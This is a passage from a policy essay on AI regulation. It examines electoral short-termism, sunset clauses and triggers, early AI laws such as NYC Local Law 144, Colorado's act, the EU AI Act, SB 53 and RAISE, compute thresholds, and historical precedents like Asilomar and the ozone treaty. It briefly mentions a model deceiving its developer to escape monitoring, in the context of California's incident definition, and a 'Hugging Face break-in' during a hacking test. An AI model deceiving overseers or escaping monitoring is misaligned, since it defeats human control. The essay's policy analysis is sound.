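Short horizons are a particularly poor explanation for Trump, who cannot run again, though he may still care about his party's chances or his reputation. Other explanations fit better. *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), The Week's round-up of press commentary, quotes one writer who notes that Trump called the warnings from AI insiders a "HOAX" and that his family business has invested heavily in AI. Another writes that many in the administration fear a pause would help China and damage a stock market that depends on AI.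 Trump may doubt the danger, have a financial interest, want to beat China, or all three, none of which requires him to neglect the future.

Party loyalty explains less than it seems to. The same round-up mentions two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, who are pursuing state rules in defiance of Trump's approach. Legislators may also fail to act because they do not understand the technology. The journalist Alan Rusbridger makes this case in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, recalling a senator who in 2018 had to ask Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if it was free. Rusbridger counts only one British MP with real expertise in AI, but that figure came from ChatGPT and deserves little weight. If ignorance is the obstacle, technical staff for legislatures would help more than any change to the electoral calendar.

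Past inaction is weak evidence about how politicians' time in office affects their response to long-term risk. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier only in November 2026, and few politicians have had to vote on a binding AI rule since then.

### Laws made in a hurry

A government that neglects a danger before an incident may overreact after one, because voters are then paying attention. In 1991, after a series of dog attacks in Britain, the House of Commons passed the Dangerous Dogs Act through all its stages in one day. The act banned dogs by type, and owners and police spent years arguing in court over which animals were pit bull terriers. In 1997 Parliament changed the law so that judges no longer had to order the death of every banned dog. If Congress wrote a superintelligence ban in the week after an accident, its definition of superintelligence could lead to similar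 disputes.

Hurried laws can also outlast the alarm that produced them. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials later relied on one of its provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Rusbridger writes that when Edward Snowden revealed such programmes in 2013, most lawmakers, who were responsible for overseeing them, had no real grasp of what bulk collection was.

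An alarming event can also draw attention away from other dangers. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 a person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. A shift in priorities towards terrorism appears to explain the fall. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. After the Hugging Face break-in, legislators might similarly write strict rules about hacking and forget biological weapons.

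To avoid both neglect and haste, politicians could debate a bill in a quiet year and keep it ready. They would still have to find time for a subject few voters were asking about, and short-termism does most harm at that stage.

### Remedies and their records

Delegating decisions to an independent agency makes them less dependent on the timing of elections. Many governments, for example, gave central banks control of interest rates partly because ministers were tempted to cut rates before elections. Countries with independent central banks have generally had lower inflation, though economists dispute how much of this is due to independence. But anyone can check whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target, because statisticians publish inflation every month. There is no comparable measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe, so neither voters nor legislators could easily tell a careful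 AI regulator from one that was timid or captured by industry.

Independence also depends on politicians who respect it. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed removal only for specified kinds of failure. Independence also doesn't guarantee public trust. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) describes experiments in which support for a fuel tax to repair roads was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than when Congress would. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people, while a rule that reserved the money for one purpose worked better. For AI, this suggests paying for model testing with a levy on developers that is reserved for that purpose, and giving the work to a body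 that people already trust.

Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, whose job is to represent people not yet born. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long term, and the commissioner advises them, reviews their decisions and publishes recommendations, which they must respond to but need not follow. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, against the advice of a planning inspector. Howe may have influenced the decision, but the first minister also thought the road too expensive.

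Stronger offices have had trouble surviving. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills. Members of parliament found this intrusive and appointed no successor when the first term ended in 2006. An AI commissioner might put useful warnings on the record, but would be unlikely to stop a training run that the government wanted.

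A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which should be especially useful for hurried laws. The PATRIOT Act applied sunset clauses to 16 surveillance provisions, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the provision used to collect phone records in bulk until 2015, when it ended the practice, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. But Congress let the federal assault weapons ban expire in 2004. In both cases the outcome depended on who held power when the date came. A sunset clause in an AI law would guarantee another vote, and the industry's donors could prepare for it as well as anyone else.

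Automatic triggers are supposed to spare politicians that vote. Pension systems have used them for decades, tying benefits to life expectancy or to the number of workers for each pensioner. In *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, Weaver (2011) examined the triggers in Canada, Sweden and Germany and concluded that they tend to erode, especially when the losses they would impose are large and an election is near. Helmut Kohl's government adopted one in Germany in 1997, and Gerhard Schröder's government, which came next, withdrew it. Triggers last longest where the parties that agreed on them keep cooperating.

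Politicians like triggers because voters cannot easily see how much they will lose, but Weaver also found that this works against the reforms. They are partly meant to make workers save more or retire later, and workers who cannot see the coming cuts have less reason to do either. Politicians may also be tempted to interfere with the forecasts that activate a trigger. The weakest trigger in his survey comes from the American reform of 1983, under which a modest cut in pension increases begins only when Social Security's main fund falls below 20% of a year's spending, by which time the crisis has arrived.

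An AI trigger would come under more pressure than these. It might halt one of the most valuable products in the economy because of a test result that few voters could interpret, perhaps shortly before the November 2028 presidential election. Both parties would need to have voted for it, and the companies would need to have accepted the test beforehand. Even then, a president who wanted to ignore the trigger could probably find an expert to dispute the result.

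### Telling short-termism from honest doubt

A legislator who opposes an AI rule because of the next election will usually say the same things as one who thinks the danger is imaginary, but their votes should differ when the terms of the rule change.

| Main reason for opposing a rule | Change most likely to win support |
|---|---|
| The next election | The same rule, with costs that start after the election |
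| Doubt about the danger | A rule that binds only if outside tests find a specified danger |
| Rivalry with China | A rule that binds only once China accepts the same inspections |
| Pressure from donors | An exemption for the donors' companies |
| Lack of understanding | A demonstration of what the models can do |

The first change best separates legislators who care mainly about the next election from those who think the rule is pointless. If the rule's costs begin after the election, as they did with Thatcher's pension cuts, legislators worried about the election should become much more willing to support it, while those who think it pointless should still oppose it. The second change separates the two groups less well, because a rule that may never take effect also postpones its costs.

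Researchers could also compare members of Congress who face voters soon with those who do not. Senators who won in 2026 serve until January 2033, four years longer than representatives elected on the same day, and some members of both houses will announce their retirement. If short-termism is the obstacle, retiring members should support binding rules more than similar colleagues who are running again. List and Sturm's findings on governors suggest that the opposite could happen. Given the polls, members who need votes might be more likely to support rules, in which case elections would help.

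Legislators who sincerely doubt the danger will probably also want better evidence. They can say in advance which test result or incident would change their minds, and they lose little by voting for a law that makes companies report it. A legislator who calls the danger unproven but votes against such a law is probably not acting on doubt alone.

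## What the first AI laws show about near-term regulation

People who would regulate present AI and leave superintelligence for later argue that near-term rules work because officials can see the harms and correct them, and that enforcing these rules will better prepare officials for more dangerous systems. Both claims can be tested against experience. New York City, Colorado, the European Union and China passed some of the earliest AI laws, and California and New York State have since passed laws for frontier models. The record of these laws is short and patchy, but it is better evidence than either side of the debate had in 2023.

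### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate divided by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Federal officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and keep using the software.

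Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers, searching as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports posted by 18 employers and notices posted by 13.

Many of the employers that show no sign of complying may be exempt. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's judgement. Two companies could therefore use the same program and only one of them would need an audit, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell whether the rest are exempt or breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

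Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their results. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while published evidence of bias could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. Employers with the worst results have the most to lose by publishing. So although 96% of the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, this is weak evidence about the employers that published nothing.

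Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and this missing data can change the impact ratio. In the example above, suppose 20 more women applied, did not state their sex and were rejected. The women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8.

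In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17. The department had not asked the city's technology office for help, although it could have.

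WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has since given the department more money, more staff and a research division. The department also accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. But better enforcement would not fix the audits themselves. Stanford researchers found that hiring tools can pass their audits and still discriminate by race and role (Dunham, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). For example, software that favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs might look fair on average.

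Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, but an older law has produced at least one clear result. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled the first case of bias in hiring software, against a company whose system automatically rejected older applicants. The case supports the argument for relying on existing law, but only for discrimination obvious enough for a victim to notice.

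### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024, covering AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. Companies would have had to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

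Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged it in court. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

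Even the replacement may be enforced lightly at first. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules before the first duties take effect. EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger rules.

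Colorado's experience therefore does not show whether its rules prevent discrimination, but it does show that near-term rules can be politically difficult. A law on hiring or lending affects thousands of employers and banks, many of which have their own lobbyists. Illinois has had trouble too, and by June 2026 officials there had postponed their rules on AI in hiring (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

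### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and credit. Most other uses would carry few duties or none.

ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because one model could write a poem, mark an exam or rank job applicants. During 2023 legislators added duties for general-purpose models. Developers must document how they built a model and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations.

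The duties for general-purpose models were a late addition to the EU's AI Act, but they took effect in August 2025, before much of the original plan. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed those for uses such as hiring to December 2027. The technical standards that companies needed were also late. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* reports that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence in the decision to revise the Act.

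In the EU, the rules for frontier models turned out to be easier to start than the rules for present uses of AI, probably because they apply to few companies. People who favour near-term rules often present them as the practical alternative to speculative ones, and the EU's experience weakens their argument that governments should begin with present uses because those rules are ready. It does not prove that the frontier rules are effective.

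Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser's essay in The Regulatory Review defends revision as "a crucial feature" of regulating anything that keeps changing. But revision improves a rule only if it has been in force long enough to produce evidence, or if the drafters have found a mistake some other way. The EU postponed the hiring rules before anyone could learn from them.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 29 European experts, hardly any of them from industry. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on scope or technical detail. New York City's experience only partly supports this view. The city enforced its law poorly, but even a diligent inspector would have struggled because the law let each employer decide whether it applied.

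### China's quick revisions

China's internet regulator published rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video, on 25 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. By 15 August 2023 China had a second set of rules in force, which used the term "generative AI" instead. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats the first set as a striking case of rules that became obsolete almost at once.

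The 2022 rules were still partly useful after ChatGPT. They required companies to label synthetic content, and the 2023 measures required providers to label images and videos according to those rules. The regulator had described the technology badly but had picked a duty that still made sense, and it added what was missing in less than nine months.

In the worked example on acting early, an early rule did much better when a government could revise it easily. China's regulator could do that because it issues such rules itself, without a vote in a legislature. The drawback is that an agency with this power can also extend its rules quickly, and China's measures include controls on political content. A democracy could copy part of the method by having legislators set the legal duty and letting an agency update the technical definitions, with a right for legislators to object.

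### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and RAISE

California's legislature tried to regulate frontier models more strictly in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

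Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that rules based on a model's size and cost could create a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but requires much less of developers.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using such models internally. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Whistleblowers get legal protection, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require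 audits, impose a shutdown duty or ban risky releases.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

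Publishing a plan gives outsiders something to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its own published framework required. OpenAI denied this and called the wording ambiguous. Whoever was right, the dispute was about a written promise and a named model. Outsiders had nothing that specific to check for most employers in New York City.

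The incident rules are weaker. IFP found that neither state's law would have forced OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless the deception happens in a test designed to produce it. The break-in injured nobody and happened during a hacking test. Legislators wrote the definition around disasters, so it leaves out the kind of accident that might warn of a disaster.

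### The 10^26 line as a case of misfit

The number 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above that size. No model known at the time had been trained with that much computation. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used the number in SB 1047. They kept it in SB 53, and New York's legislators adopted it for RAISE.

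A compute threshold has several advantages. Before training a model, a company can estimate how much compute it will use, so it knows whether the law will apply. Small developers can't reach the threshold by accident. In 2023, more compute was also a fairly good sign of a more capable model.

According to Jared Kaplan on 4 December 2026, most of that year's Claude models fall below the threshold in California's definition of a "frontier model", including some that advanced the frontier. If he counted as the statute does, the definition leaves out some of the most capable models in the world.

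Some of SB 53's duties apply to companies and others to individual models. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, one model above the compute threshold. Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic has presumably crossed the threshold and must still publish a plan. But the duty to publish a report before release applies only to models above the threshold, as do the rules on incidents and internal use. Even the whistleblower protections largely depend on a definition of catastrophic risk that refers to frontier models. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could release a very capable model below the threshold without a report. The law would not cover a company that never crossed the threshold.

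Which computation to count is also open to argument. California's law counts the first training run and later training, such as fine-tuning, but does not say whether to include the computation a larger model used to write training material for a smaller one. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed one form of this problem by covering some models trained to imitate a frontier model.

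The laws differ a good deal in how easily anyone can repair them.

| Law | Line, in operations | Who can move the line | Can officials cover a model below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | Yes, by designating it |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, plus $100 million in cost | A state agency, from 2027 | No |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature | No |

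A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the EU's threshold but below California's. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation because of its abilities or number of users. SB 53 only requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Kaplan made his statement four weeks before that deadline.

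Lowering California's compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, would help for between about seven months and two years at the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites. Tying the duties to the company would work for longer. Once a developer had crossed the threshold and earned more than $500 million in a year, the law could cover its most capable models however it trained them. The revenue test would still exempt students and small firms.

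This is good evidence for Leicht's warning about misfit, since the threshold failed within about a year of SB 53 taking effect. But the failure did little damage, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. If the threshold wrongly excludes a model, the public misses a report. If a treaty or a ban depended on the same threshold, a company could legally train a dangerous model. Being able to correct the definition quickly therefore matters more for stricter rules.

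### Which measures serve both aims

Baum (2016), a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that governments need not choose between addressing present AI and addressing superintelligence. He proposed three kinds of work that would help with both. AI researchers could judge their work by its benefit to society instead of capability alone. They could study technical problems that occur at every level of AI ability, such as how to stop a machine from causing harm as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Governments could also build closer links with people who understand the technology, because officials had little capacity to make good policy and companies paid experts far more than governments did.

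Ten years later it is possible to be more specific about laws.

| Measure | Value for present harms | Value for superintelligence risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | High: reveals failures that keep recurring | High, if it covers internal use and near misses |
| Government testing capacity | High: officials can check companies' claims | High: officials may find dangerous abilities before release |
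| Security rules | High: protect customers' data and services | High: make it harder to steal a model, or for one to escape |
| Liability | High: compensates victims and encourages care | Moderate: no company could pay for a global catastrophe |
| Bias audits and hiring notices | Potentially high | Very low |
| Age checks for companion chatbots | Potentially high | Very low |
| Waiting periods for automated AI research | Low | Potentially high |
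| Bans on superintelligence | Low | Potentially high |

These are judgements, and much depends on how a law is worded. A hotline for job applicants is a form of incident reporting, but it would not have revealed the Hugging Face break-in. To serve both aims, a reporting law has to cover what happens inside a developer's laboratory, including accidents that hurt nobody.

Liability is the most limited of the four shared measures. Suppose a company worth $500 billion risks causing $2 trillion of damage. The company can lose at most a quarter of that amount, so it has too little reason to be careful. Liability could not be enforced at all after an accident that killed everyone. It still gives companies a reason to prevent smaller accidents, and some of the same precautions would reduce the larger risk.

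The strongest support for Baum's third proposal comes from New York City, where officials found one problem in 32 documents and auditors found 17 in the same documents. A regulator that cannot spot a missing figure in a hiring audit is unlikely to spot a misleading safety test on a frontier model. But this is an argument for hiring experts, and passing a near-term law does not guarantee that a government will hire them. The city had such a law for more than two years without acquiring the skill to enforce it.

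The United Kingdom's experience supports the same conclusion. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how successive governments left existing regulators to deal with AI at the point of use. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane". After ChatGPT appeared, ministers concluded that the existing regulators might not be enough and set up the AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks of advanced AI. Years of regulating particular uses had not given ministers the testing staff they wanted, but the earlier approach did not stop them from changing course and building the institute within a year of ChatGPT's release.

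Near-term rules can also make later ones harder to pass. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's as an example of overreach. The administration wants a federal ban on state regulation of AI development, which would threaten SB 53 and RAISE too, so opposition to a clumsy law on hiring could remove a sensible one on frontier models.

New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 to protect residents from AI harms, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026). The attorney general will also enforce RAISE. If the same lawyers and technical staff handle both consumer cases and RAISE, the consumer cases could make them better at questioning a frontier developer.

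### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about different dangers.

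The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This large, direct test is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the risks of AI.

But the experiments measured opinions just after people read a few headlines. They could not show what years of coverage would do, or whether busy legislators would respond the same way.

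The record so far suggests that legislatures can address both present harms and superintelligence risk. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. On 5 October 2026, New York's City Council heard evidence on AI from technology companies, union leaders and whistleblowers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the same hearing that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the present path. Colorado's law ran into business opposition and a lawsuit, and there is no sign that a debate about superintelligence crowded it out. These cases are only suggestive, because nobody knows what bills legislators would have written with more time.

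### What data would settle the matter

Hiring laws lack a count of the employers that ought to comply. A city could require every large employer to register whether it uses screening software and to explain any exemption it claims. Officials could then inspect a random sample to estimate the share that break the law, which Wright and colleagues could not estimate.

Compliance with a law would not show that it reduces discrimination. Researchers could test whether it does by sending employers matched applications that differ only in signs of race or sex. To reliably distinguish a call-back rate of 8% from one of 10%, they would need about 3,200 applications from each group. To measure whether a law had changed the gap, they would need several times as many, sent before and after the law took effect, in both the state that passed it and a similar state that did not. In Colorado, they would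 have to finish the first round before 1 January 2027. The EU's postponement gives researchers there another year.

Every quarter, officials could list the ten most capable models and publish how many of them a frontier law covers. If the share kept falling, they would know that the law's definition was failing before a company told them. They could also compare the incidents that developers report to California with those that later become public through victims, journalists or other governments. If developers reported most incidents before they became public, the law would be working as a source of warning.

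Whether near-term regulation prepares officials for superintelligence is harder to measure, but the comptroller's review offers a method. An independent tester could plant known errors in a set of frontier safety reports and give the same reports to two equally qualified groups of officials, one that has spent years enforcing near-term rules and one that has not. If the experienced group found no more errors than the other group, a government that wanted expertise in frontier models would have to build it directly.

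## Early and late regulation of technologies that already existed

The first AI laws have been in force for only a few years, too short a time to judge their long-term effects. Governments have regulated other new technologies for a century, and historians and economists have had decades to study the results. In each of the six cases below, the technology already existed and somebody had warned about it. Some governments acted before the harm was certain, while others waited for proof.

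### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the new molecule into living bacteria. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that this might be dangerous, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that made it possible to combine DNA from any two organisms.

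In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg asked scientists to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments because nobody knew whether the results would be harmless. Every laboratory complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the moratorium and sorted experiments by risk. They recommended stricter containment for riskier experiments and said a few should not go ahead at all. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this model in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies also followed the guidelines, although they did not have to.

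The feared organisms never appeared. NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in, and by 2015 they restricted very little. Caution delayed three types of experiment by about seven months and led to some years of containment rules that turned out to be stricter than necessary. It also made laboratories safer, because scientists from other fields had been handling microbes carelessly.

This outcome does not show that the same process would have coped with a real danger. Grace imagines organisms escaping once a month and precautions that halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions halve the problem. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month. One of the real safeguards, a strain of *E. coli* that supposedly could not survive outside a laboratory, was hardier than its designers believed. Berg and others also noticed that scientists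 tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not.

Historians were less admiring at the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference than the participants had been. Benjamin Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually produced "reactive distrust". Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) reports that Shobita Parthasarathy thinks the conference may have made scientists worse at considering public concerns around the world. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), the scientists publicly announced their own restraint before anyone could impose it. The organisers had excluded biological weapons and human genetic engineering from the agenda. Alexander Capron, who was there, told Michigan Public (2025) that fears about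 safety had prompted the meeting, but that most participants were far more excited about the prospect of doing the research.

In 2015 Grace saw two large differences between Asilomar and efforts to make AI safe. Few leading AI researchers were worried, and the danger from AI was more than 15 years away, whereas Berg's laboratory planned to do his experiment next. Both differences have since shrunk. Hinton and Bengio have called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and some forecasters expect superintelligence within two years.

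Funding is now the more important difference. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored its guidelines, but AI companies raise money from investors who want faster progress. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, doubts that even biologists could reach a voluntary agreement like Asilomar today, because their field is now much larger and more commercial.

### The ozone layer

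In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most refrigerators and spray cans. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when manufacturers could switch to other propellants cheaply.

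In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others suspected changing winds or the solar cycle. In September 1987, while American research aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole to find the cause, diplomats in Montreal agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. Evidence that chlorine was responsible came out about two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. They relied on the 1974 theory that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, and on measurements showing that chlorine was building up.

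Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they understood the most alarming evidence, but 13 years after the first warning, so it can be counted as either early or late.

The Montreal Protocol's first targets were too weak, since chlorine levels in the atmosphere would have kept rising even if every country had met them. But the treaty required expert reviews at least every four years and let a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for all members without new ratification. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries to switch. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

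The ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in about 2066, according to the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel. The protocol also had unusually favourable economics. In a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited official US estimates that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The estimated benefits were still about $1.4 trillion if the United States cut its CFCs and no other country did. No one has shown that a country would gain so much from restraining AI while its rivals continued to develop it.

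Industry could also develop substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation made the investment worthwhile, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Substitutes were available in time partly because governments had shown they were serious about regulation.

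A tonne of CFCs made in 1995 also did as much damage as a tonne made in 1975, so a limit in tonnes stayed equally strict, whereas a limit on computing operations becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scientists can detect illegal CFC emissions by measuring the atmosphere, but they cannot detect a secret AI training run that way. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

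### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stops engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and public health scientists warned of the danger before leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill.

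The manufacturer suspended sales of leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, anticipated Collingridge's dilemma by half a century when he predicted that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed.

The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to do its work. Its researchers examined 252 men, many of them drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But the committee warned that years of widespread use might have effects that a short study could not detect. It asked the government to keep investigating, but Congress did not fund the work. The lead and car industries funded the research of Robert Kehoe, the leading expert for about 40 years. Kehoe insisted that critics prove harm at ordinary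 levels of exposure, while his own laboratory held most of the data.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that industry had raised the lead in people's bodies to about 100 times its natural level. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

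GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on a known one. Leaded petrol involved both. Officials in 1925 knew that lead could kill factory workers but let sales resume. They did not know what small doses would do to children, and they did not find out because nobody independent was studying the question. Historians such as David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz emphasise that the industry made its critics prove harm. The industry also had alternatives. Thomas Midgley, who developed the lead additive, knew that blending alcohol into petrol reduced knocking.

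A government today would have far less time to correct such a mistake with AI. Leaded gasoline did its damage over half a century, and the lead in people's blood fell within a few years once they burned less of it. But the dependence on industry data is similar. METR's evidence that Anthropic's research is speeding up came from the company's own records, and Anthropic decided how much of that evidence the public could read.

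### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996. That year British ministers admitted that a fatal brain disease in people probably came from beef they had called safe, and many Europeans stopped believing official assurances about food. The European Union had approved several GM crops by October 1998, but it then approved no more for over five years.

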